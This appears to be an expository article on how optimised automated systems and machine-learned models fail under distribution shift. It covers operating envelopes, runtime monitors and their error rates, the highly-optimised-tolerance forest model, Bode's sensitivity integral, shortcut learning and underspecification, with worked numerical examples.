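# How optimised automated systems fail outside the conditions they were built for, and how well people and machines detect it

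## Operating bounds, distribution shift and what a monitor has to do

Engineers tune an automated system to do well under the conditions they expect it to meet. An autopilot holds a course at ordinary speeds and loads, a trading program exploits price patterns from recent markets, and the accuracy of a machine-learned classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories after training on labelled examples) depends on the examples in its training set. When conditions differ from those expected, the system can keep producing output that looks normal but is wrong, and a person or another machine has to detect the error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that safety engineers and machine-learning researchers have worked on automatic detection largely separately. The two fields' vocabularies overlap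 but don't match, so this section begins with definitions.

### Written and implicit envelopes

The operating envelope of a system is the range of conditions for which people designed, trained or tested it. For an aircraft's structure it is a chart. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002) requires a large aeroplane to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the boundary of this chart, and the same boundary fixes the aeroplane's structural operating limits. The load factor n is lift divided by weight: 1 in level flight, 2 in a steady turn banked at 60 degrees. A neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) gives the upper edge as a formula. The aeroplane must withstand at least

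n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000),

where W is the maximum takeoff weight in pounds, with a floor of 2.5 and no obligation to go above 3.8. A 20,000-pound aeroplane needs 2.9, and anything from 50,000 pounds upwards needs 2.5. An airspeed indicator and an accelerometer are enough to tell which side of the line the aeroplane is on.

For road vehicles, the operating bounds are usually called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering standard SAE J3016, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function, including restrictions on weather, place and time of day. For example, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer its Drive Pilot system to the public on designated highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit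 excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must also detect when the defined conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control back to a human driver.

A learned model has a different kind of envelope, set by whatever its training data happened to contain. People often use machine learning because they cannot specify the task in full, and for the same reason they cannot write a complete envelope. Even when engineers do write one, it may fit the data badly. Dario and colleagues worked with a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The specification called for clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone. The cone extended from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and 4 degrees to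 either side, with further bounds on descent angle, roll, pitch and yaw. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside the cone, and the team discarded the rest. While the system was running, they could check only the cone, because the data carried no record of weather or lighting.

The two envelopes can therefore differ in several ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates them with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the written specification. A rare European sign lies inside it, but appears in so few training images that the model may not learn it. The model may also miss a sign that is in the training data, because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score and those settings left a gap at that sign. Checking signs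 against the specification would flag only the Chinese one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and shifting distributions

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data a model was trained on. An anomaly is a single observation or event that departs from an expected pattern, whether or not it causes an error. That pattern need not come from training data. A £9,000 payment is an anomaly for a customer who normally spends £50, even if the fraud model was trained on thousands of payments of that size.

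No sharp boundary separates inputs that are like the training data from inputs that are unlike it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs in steps. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original photographs to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't settle at which step the photographs became out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues conclude that any boundary involves a subjective choice, and that strictly the only inputs certain to be in distribution are the training data themselves.

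X is the input and Y is the correct answer. P(X) describes how often each kind of input turns up in a population, and P(Y given X) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. Their product is the joint distribution P(X, Y), which also equals P(X given Y) times P(Y). *Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution in the training data and the one met in use. Shift that develops over time after deployment is called drift. Researchers distinguish three pure forms of distribution shift.

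In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, P(Y given X), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Dark images become common, but what counts as a pedestrian doesn't change. A classifier that had learned the best possible rule for every input would still have the best rule, but any other classifier can make more errors if it learned the rule poorly for the inputs that are now common.

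In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X given Y) stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic in which a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms. P(Y given X) can also change under label shift, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pattern of symptoms occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. If 2% of patients have the disease, a patient with the pattern has a 14% chance of having it (0.016 divided by 0.114). If 20% of patients have it, the chance is 67% (0.16 divided by 0.24). A diagnostic model trained when the rate was 2% would therefore underestimate the chance of disease in patients with the pattern once the rate had risen to 20%.

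In concept drift, P(Y given X) changes even though P(X) may not. For example, the same patchy haze on a chest X-ray that doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, be COVID-19 pneumonia. If P(X) has not changed, unlabelled data from before and after the drift have the same distribution, so software that examines only inputs cannot detect it.

These forms are idealisations. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates what each one changes and what it holds fixed, leaving some cells blank because the literature often does not specify them. Usage also varies. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply "concept drift" to any change in P(Y given X), which would include the pandemic case. They also describe shifts in the recorded data that do not reflect a change in the world. In their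 example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much each one listens. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, in which case more of them are likely to leave, or because a fault in the data pipeline fills in zeros while subscribers carry on as before. The shift in the inputs can look the same in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model, while the second calls for repairing the pipeline.

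### Unfamiliar cases and wrong answers

None of these definitions requires the model to be wrong, and a model can also be wrong on familiar inputs. A hypothetical classifier might handle 10,000 cases a day, 1% of them unlike its training data. If its error rate is 4% on familiar cases and 40% on unfamiliar ones, it will make about 396 errors a day on familiar cases and 40 on unfamiliar ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
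|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 9,504 | 396 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar cases | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All cases | 9,564 | 436 | 10,000 |

The overall error rate is 4.36%, barely above the rate on familiar cases, even though the rate on unfamiliar cases is ten times higher. If the classifier got every unfamiliar case wrong, the day's errors would rise from 436 to 496 and overall accuracy would fall only from 95.64% to 95.04%. A new version with an error rate of 3% on familiar cases and 100% on unfamiliar ones would make 397 errors a day, so it would count as an improvement if judged by overall accuracy. Good overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a system performs at the edges of its operating range.

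The table also shows that most errors, 396 of 436, fall on familiar cases. This is partly a result of the chosen numbers, but the effect is real. The network that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on. They then tested how a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, would perform on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images with two networks. In the most favourable tests, the unfamiliar images belonged to categories the network could not name, so every answer it gave for them was wrong. Even there, the perfect detector let through more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse on images that had been altered or deliberately attacked, where it also rejected many correct answers.

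Guérin and colleagues infer that a monitor should try to detect wrong answers directly, whatever their source, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned to detect out-of-distribution inputs generally do less well at detecting failures. Wrong answers are harder to detect than such inputs, though, because they may show no outward sign. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes inputs that look perfectly valid and yield a confident output, even though the internal features the model normally relies on are absent.

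### Judging a monitor

A monitor is any person or machine that watches a system to catch its failures. Its miss rate is the share of failures it doesn't catch, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal cases on which it raises an alarm. Both rates are easy to misread because different authors divide by different totals. A perfect OOD detector attached to the invented classifier would reject all 100 unfamiliar cases, of which the classifier gets 40 wrong and 60 right. If a failure means a wrong answer, the detector's miss rate is 91% (396 of 436) and its false alarm rate is 0.6% (60 of 9,564), but if a failure means an unfamiliar case, both rates are zero.

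Dario and colleagues measured three real monitors on the runway task. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing cone, another compared brightness and similar properties of each image with the training images, and a third looked for abnormal values inside the model. The model was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images, by a strict standard of accuracy. With all three monitors running, undetected errors made up 10.5% of all images and rejected correct answers made up 31.1%, which works out to 52% of errors missed and 39% of correct answers rejected. The third monitor alone missed 80% of the errors and rejected 8% of the correct answers. Adding the other two monitors reduced misses but caused many more false alarms, and Dario and colleagues judge that the system was then available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

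Whether such a trade is worth making depends on what each mistake costs and on the prevalence of failures, meaning the share of monitored cases that are real failures. If p is the prevalence, the expected cost per case is

p × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (false alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm).

For the invented classifier, p is 4.36%. Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds about 96 false alarms a day, while lowering the miss rate by one point catches about four more errors. This trade is worthwhile only if a miss does at least about 22 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true for a landing aircraft, but it probably isn't for a system that sorts customer complaints. The required ratio rises as failures become rarer.

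Extra errors accumulate during the detection delay, the time between the start of a failure and its discovery. If the unfamiliar share of the classifier's cases rises from 1% to 5%, errors go from 436 to 580 a day, and a month's delay adds about 4,300 errors. Delays of that length are plausible wherever the correct answer arrives late. Leest and colleagues give the example of loan defaults, which lenders learn of only months after the lending decision.

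A monitor can have two jobs, and delay means something different for each. The first is to judge a single case as it arrives, in time to block the answer or pass the case to a person. The second is to watch a stream of cases, usually by dividing it into windows of a day or a week and comparing each window with an earlier batch whose correct answers are known. A rise in the share of unfamiliar cases from 1% to 5% is visible only in the stream, since each unfamiliar case may look exactly like those of the month before. However, a stream monitor can show nothing unusual on a day when one strange case led to a disaster.

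Software or a person can do either job. An automated monitor is software that watches a system's inputs, internal states, outputs or actions and raises an alarm or blocks. A human monitor is a person who watches the system and must notice when it fails and step in, without being prompted. That is a heavier duty than the California permit gives a Drive Pilot owner, who must stay behind the wheel and take over when the car recognises a limit and prompts them. One person also can't check every case when there are many. At a minute each, the classifier's 10,000 daily cases would take about 167 hours to check, or some 21 people working eight-hour shifts, to find 436 errors.

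## Why optimising for expected conditions makes a system fragile in others

The invented classifier's error rate is ten times higher on unfamiliar cases only by assumption. A theory called highly optimised tolerance gives one reason to expect such gaps in real systems. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that when designers or natural selection push a system towards high output in the presence of a hazard, the system becomes robust to that hazard but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated changes. Their main example is a forest.

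### The forest model

The forest is a square grid, 32 sites on a side in Carlson and Doyle's examples, and each site either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold a tree after the spark. Planting more trees raises the possible harvest, but it also joins trees into larger clusters that burn together. When a forester plants at random, the yield rises with density up to a critical point, where one connected cluster begins to span the forest, and then falls.

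A forester who chooses where each tree goes can plant far more densely by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. The best layout depends on where sparks are likely to land, which the forester might estimate from past fires. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the best layout is a set of equal cells. Carlson and Doyle mostly used an uneven pattern, in which sparks were common in one part of the grid and thinned out elsewhere like the tail of a Gaussian bell curve. They started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This left many firebreaks where sparks were likely and few elsewhere, and the yield exceeded 0.9.

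Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how large each patch of trees between firebreaks should be. Let the forest have area 1, and let p be the density of expected sparks at a given point, meaning the chance that the spark lands in a small region around that point, divided by the region's area. Let s be the area of the patch containing the point, all of which burns if the spark lands there. The average loss to fire is then the integral of p × s over the forest.

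Firebreaks also reduce the yield, since no trees grow on them. The firebreak around a patch costs a × g × d × s^((d−1)/d). Here a is the cost per unit length of firebreak, g is a number of order 1 that depends on the shape of the patches, and d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions the cost is 2ag√s. A square patch has a perimeter of 4√s and shares each side with a neighbour, so it accounts for 2√s of firebreak, and g is 1. Dividing the cost by the patch's area gives the cost per unit area, agd × s^(−1/d), and the mean yield is

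Y = 1 − ∫ p s − agd ∫ s^(−1/d).

Larger patches need less firebreak but burn more when a spark hits them. If s grows by a small amount, the expected fire loss rises by p times that amount, and the cost of firebreaks falls by ag × s^(−(d+1)/d) times that amount. The yield is highest where the two are equal, which gives

s = (ag/p)^(d/(d+1)).

In two dimensions the exponent is 2/3, so where sparks are expected 1,000 times less often, patches are 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times larger and each spark burns 100 times as much. This works well as long as sparks follow the expected pattern. Fires are then 1,000 times rarer in the large patches, so the average loss per unit area there is a tenth of the loss where sparks are common.

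The formula treats patch size as varying smoothly from point to point. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, show that this approximation works where firebreaks are dense but fails where they are sparse, which is where the largest patches lie. In two dimensions, the smooth formula predicts that fires above a given size become about 32 times rarer when that size increases tenfold. For real forest fires the figure is only about 3, according to measurements that Newman and colleagues cite. A version of the model for sparse firebreaks matches the real figure much better. The factor of 100 is therefore a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

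### Changed sparks and broken firebreaks

Suppose, as an invented example, that one half of a forest receives 1,000 sparks for every one in the other half, and that the optimal patches in the high-risk half each cover 0.1% of the forest. The formula then gives patches of 10% in the low-risk half, so there are 500 small patches and five large ones. If sparks follow the expected pattern, each burns 0.11% of the forest on average. If sparks become equally likely everywhere while the patches stay the same, half of them land among the large patches and the average loss rises to 5.05%, about 46 times as much.

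Carlson and Doyle report the same effect for a layout optimised for sparks with a Gaussian distribution. Large fires are rare under that distribution, but when sparks are spread uniformly instead, the frequency of fires increases in proportion to their size. They cite an unpublished calculation for this. It happens because the probability that a uniformly random spark hits a patch equals the patch's share of the area.

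With the same total length of firebreak, the forester could instead have divided the two-part forest into about 302 equal patches, each covering 0.33% of it. A spark would burn one patch wherever it landed. That loss is three times what the optimised layout loses under the expected pattern, but a fifteenth of what the optimised layout loses under the uniform one.

The optimised layout is also sensitive to small errors in construction. If a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread through it to the next patch. In the two-part forest, the worst place for such a tree is between a small patch and a large one. The spark has a 0.02% chance of hitting the large patch and a 0.2% chance of hitting the small one. Once a tree connects them, a spark in either patch burns both, so the large patch becomes 11 times as likely to burn. This one tree raises the average loss across the whole forest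 by about 18%.

Randomly planted forests don't have these weaknesses. Carlson and Doyle point out that the distribution of fire sizes in a random forest doesn't depend on where sparks land, and that moving a few trees doesn't change it. But the random forest they compared with their designs had the largest fires on average, even though it had the fewest trees. In *Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity*, Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle modelled a series of forests between these two extremes, in which the forester controls some features of the layout but not every site. They found a sequence of trade-offs in robustness as the forester gains more control.

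### A risk-averse design

Newman and colleagues object to maximising average yield even if the forecast of sparks is correct and every firebreak is sound. The layout with the highest average yield still allows occasional disastrous fires, and a forester may reasonably give more weight to avoiding them than the average does. They compare the problem to gambling, where maximising total return leads to certain ruin, which a gambler can avoid by accepting a lower return.

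Their alternative is to maximise average utility, where the utility of a fire that burns a share s of the forest is

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α.

When α is 1, this is the same as minimising the average loss. Lower values put more weight on large fires. With α at −3, for example, a fire that burns 90% of the forest is about 143 times as bad as one that burns half of it, compared with 1.8 times as bad when α is 1. When α is below zero, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad, so the best layout leaves no chance of it.

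The loss in mean yield was small in their simulations. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites with Gaussian sparks, the mean yield was 0.904 for the ordinary optimum, 0.900 with α at −3, and 0.888 with α at −5. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss could be larger in other models, or where firebreaks are expensive.

They also conjecture, but did not test, that a risk-averse layout would cope better with a changed spark pattern or a faulty firebreak, because its largest patches are smaller. The idea can be tried on the two-part forest by using their formula and keeping the length of firebreak the same.

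| Layout | Patch in high-risk half | Patch in low-risk half | Mean loss, expected sparks | Mean loss, uniform sparks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yield | 0.10% | 10% | 0.11% | 5.05% |
| Risk-averse, α = −3 | 0.10% | 8.2% | 0.11% | 4.1% |
| Equal patches | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

The conjecture holds in this example, but the improvement is modest. The utility function penalises fires that consume a large share of the forest, and a 10% fire is not large enough for the penalty to matter much. Guarding against large fires is different from allowing for uncertainty about where fires will start, and a layout that does one may do little about the other.

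### Bode's sensitivity integral

Control theory contains a similar limit, and this one is a theorem. An autopilot is a feedback controller: it measures how far the aircraft has departed from its commanded course and moves the control surfaces to reduce the error. Some disturbances are slow, such as a gradual change in wind, and others are rapid. The sensitivity S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω. Feedback halves the disturbance if the magnitude of S is 0.5, and doubles it if the magnitude is 2. The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that, under certain conditions,

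∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Suppression at some frequencies therefore requires amplification at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) sets out the conditions. The system must be linear, meaning that its response to two disturbances together is the sum of its responses to each, and its behaviour must not change over time. It must be stable with the feedback on. The open loop, meaning the controller and aircraft in series without feedback, must have no modes that grow by themselves, and at high frequencies ω its response must fall at least as fast as 1/ω².

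If the open loop has growing modes, the zero on the right-hand side becomes π times the sum of their growth rates, and the total amplification must exceed the total suppression. If the open-loop response falls only as 1/ω, an extra negative term appears (Frazzoli, *Bode Integral*, 2011), and the total suppression can exceed the total amplification. In one example from Emami-Naeini and de Roover, it does so by π/2.

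Even when the areas must balance, the amplification need not be severe. Suppose feedback halves every disturbance below 10 radians per second. If all the amplification must fit between 10 and 20 radians per second, feedback must double disturbances there. If the designer can spread it evenly between 10 and 110, each disturbance in that range grows by only 7%. In principle, many systems would let the designer spread it thinly over all higher frequencies, but Emami-Naeini and de Roover note that this takes more bandwidth than is usually practical. Bandwidth is limited, as firebreaks are in the forest, because sensors and actuators respond only so fast.

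The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, shows what happens when bandwidth is tight. Its airframe was unstable in pitch, so it could not fly without automatic control. In a lecture on such limits, Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, used Bode's integral to estimate how much robustness its controller could have had. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA study, reconstructs the calculation. It gives the peak amplification as

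M = exp((πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ).

In this formula, p is the growth rate of the unstable mode, Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the controller performs well, and Ωₐ is the highest frequency at which the system can control the aircraft as intended. With Stein's values of 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, the peak is 1.73. With a stable airframe, the peak would have been 1.08.

A peak below about 1.31 guarantees a phase margin of 45 degrees, a common requirement in flight control that leaves a reserve against unexpected delays. A higher peak also puts the loop closer to instability, so a smaller error in the engineers' model can make the aircraft uncontrollable. Stein recalled that design teams argued for years over who was doing what wrong, when they could have seen from the integral at the start that the task was marginal.

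Grauer confirms that the method gives useful insight but concludes that it is generally too imprecise to set limits for a real design. The value of 40 turned out to depend on the control law as well as the hardware. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, bandwidth estimates based on the hardware gave lower peaks than detailed models did. The gain and phase margins calculated directly from those models were still adequate.

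Engineers can choose which frequencies get the amplification that Bode's integral requires. If they expect mostly slow disturbances, they will sensibly put it at higher frequencies, just as the forester puts the largest patches where sparks are rare. The aircraft is then worst at handling the disturbances its designers thought unlikely.

### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

The forest model includes no firefighters, and Bode's integral assumes a controller that never changes. David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, focuses instead on how people and organisations respond to surprises. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he describes brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system beyond its limits. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch those limits when a surprise occurs.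 Woods introduced the term because people already used "resilience" in too many senses.

Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, argues that better algorithms will not remove the problem. Every system has finite resources and its surroundings keep changing, so surprises regularly occur at its limits. He cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the collapse of energy supplies in Texas. He also reports that systems are repeatedly found to be more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, but to fail less often than their design would suggest, because people adapt to fill the gaps.

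If that is right, a good safety record can be misleading. Suppose an automated system faces 50 situations a year that it cannot handle, and its operators prevent failures in 48 of them. The record shows two failures a year. If an organisation removed the operators because of that record, it would have 50 failures a year. The forest model and Bode's integral cannot show this effect because neither includes the operators.

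Demonstrations can mislead in a similar way. Safety researchers call this problem "Doyle's catch", after John Doyle, Carlson's co-author. Modern simulation and prototyping tools make it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently idealised conditions, but a working system also has to cope with less ideal ones. The high-yield layout of the two-part forest would pass most short trials. In a test with 100 sparks drawn from the expected pattern, there is a 90% chance that none would land in the low-risk half, in which case the testers would not see a large fire.

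Woods's definition doesn't specify how fast performance must fall to count as a collapse, how to locate a system's limits in advance, or how much spare capacity is enough and what is worth giving up for it. The speed of the fall matters because a fragile system need not fail suddenly. In the two-part forest, the average loss of the high-yield layout rises linearly as a larger share of sparks follows the uniform pattern, from 0.11% to 0.6% when the share is 10% and 2.6% when it is 50%. Single fires can be very large, but average performance never drops suddenly. By contrast, a small change in the aircraft can turn a stable feedback loop unstable. Highly optimised tolerance therefore explains why losses outside the expected conditions can be large, but not why they should be abrupt. Woods relies on case histories to show abruptness, and a system that degraded slowly enough for someone to repair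 it is less likely to become a famous case.

### Resource limits and assumed disturbances

*Complexity and robustness* (Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes "robust yet fragile" behaviour as one of the most important features of complex systems and not a mere artifice of engineering. The forest model supports the claim that this fragility comes from optimising with limited resources for an assumed set of disturbances, but not the broader claim that optimisation itself causes it.

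The equal patches show why the assumption about where sparks land matters. They are the best layout both for a forester who expects sparks to be equally likely everywhere and for one who wants to keep the worst possible fire small. They are also a product of optimisation, but their losses don't depend on where the spark lands. The resource limit matters just as much. As the cost of firebreaks approaches zero, so does the best patch size everywhere, and no spark can do much damage however wrong the forecast. Manning and colleagues also treat accounting for limited resources as the key part of the mechanism, and report that the exact form of the limit makes little difference to the distribution of fire sizes.

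Avoiding optimisation does not remove every trade-off. Bode's integral applies to any controller that meets its conditions, even one that nobody tried to optimise. A badly designed controller can amplify disturbances at the frequencies where they are most common.

It is less certain how far the claim extends to real systems. Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest is not a realistic model of any specific system. They point to similar behaviour in power grids, computer networks and living cells, but do not present these examples as tests of the theory. A learned model also depends on an assumed distribution, that of its training data, but it has no obvious counterpart to the firebreak.

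Engineers can also design for more than one set of conditions. Carlson and Doyle note that a forester can plan for faulty firebreaks or several sparks at once, at some loss of yield, and that engineers often simply settle for less than peak performance. Suppose the forester in the two-part forest gives the expected pattern a 95% chance and uniform sparks a 5% chance, then optimises for that mixture with the same length of firebreak. The best patches are now 0.14% and 1.6% of the forest. The average loss under the expected pattern rises from 0.11% to 0.14%, while the loss under uniform sparks falls from 5.05% to 0.85%. But the forester has to think of uniform sparks beforehand.

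## How learned models fail outside their training data

The developers of a learned model choose a type of model, a set of labelled examples and a measure of error, and training then adjusts the model until its error on the examples is low. How the model treats unfamiliar inputs is largely a by-product of this process. The developers can't see in advance which inputs would cause the most damaging failures, as a forester who chooses where the large patches of trees go can see on a map where a stray spark would do most damage.

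### What a good test score guarantees

Developers usually set aside some labelled examples at random, train the model on the rest, and test it on the ones they set aside. Both groups come from the same distribution, so the test gives a fair estimate of the error rate on further cases from that distribution. If a classifier gets 4% of 10,000 test cases wrong, a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 3.6% to 4.4%. That rate is an average over cases like the training data and doesn't apply to any other distribution.

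Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives a change of distribution. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. For a classifier that gives one of two answers,

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ.

The classifier belongs to a class of possible classifiers, such as all networks with the same layout but different weights. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The term d/2 is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach.

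The proof compares the classifier in use, h, with the best single classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most d/2 higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

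Suppose the invented classifier gives one of two answers and 1% of its daily cases come from a new distribution. Then d/2 is at most 0.01. If some classifier in the class could get everything right, λ is zero and the bound is 5%, or 500 errors a day. Getting every unfamiliar case wrong would produce 496 errors in total, so the bound is nearly as tight as possible. But for the unfamiliar cases alone, d/2 can be as high as 1, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it uninformative.

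Developers can use unlabelled inputs to estimate the distance, by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the estimated distance. Working from samples adds another term to the bound, but that term shrinks as the samples grow. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, training on reviews of other products and then telling positive reviews of clothing from negative ones. Training on more distant products led to more errors, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of tossing a coin. Ben-David and colleagues used the bound to show which quantities matter, and did not expect it to predict the error rate.

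Nobody can estimate λ in this way. Suppose the correct answer changes for 20% of cases while the inputs look the same, as in concept drift. The distance is then zero, and the source error can stay at 4%. But no classifier can be right about those cases both before and after the change, so λ is at least 0.2. Measuring λ requires labelled examples from the new setting, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. For the reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible, because a classifier that gave the right weight to every positive and negative word would probably work for any product.

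A more flexible class of models can make λ small, because some member of it may fit both settings. But the bound can still be too loose to be useful, because a larger class also contains more pairs of models that can disagree, so d can only grow. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) considers a sharper inequality that replaces d/2 with the actual gap in disagreement between h and h*. When λ is zero, this inequality reduces to the target error being at most the source error plus the difference between the two, which is true of any two numbers.

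The bound is also only an upper limit on error, and many models do well in settings where nothing guarantees that they will. Explaining why models fail in practice requires looking at what they learn.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures to shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that work on ordinary test data but fail under other conditions. Its simplest demonstration used images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned a rule based on position, so it easily sorted new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere.

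A rule based on shape would have passed the same test, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Test images with the original layout could not distinguish the three rules, however many were used. Which rule the network learned depended on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

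In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the pooled test X-rays from the first two hospitals. A network could easily have learned such a rule, since a second network they trained correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from those two sites.

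The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Much of its 0.931 score on the two hospitals combined came from telling the hospitals apart, so that score overstated how well it recognised pneumonia even in patients from the hospitals it was trained on. Its 0.815 at Indiana was roughly what it achieved within a single hospital.

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonia cases were split while keeping the overall rate constant. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network performed consistently at Indiana. When one had about ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new patients from those two hospitals, but not at Indiana. However, only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the 0.815 could plausibly be anything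 from 0.745 to 0.885. Other differences between the hospitals may also have contributed.

Using the hospital as a clue improved the network's score on the measure the developers had set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such cases structural failures, in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use the misleading feature. It cites a skin-cancer network that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the spots they judged cancerous. More thorough optimisation on the same data would only strengthen that reliance. The stars and moons example is different, because a network that used shape would have scored just as well.

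### Equal scores, different models

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test error. D'Amour and colleagues introduce the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early data perfectly. Yet under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second. A program that fits the curve will return one pair or the other depending on where its search began.

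To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the initial weights. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If the accuracies on pixelated photographs followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about ten points apart. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not usefully predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

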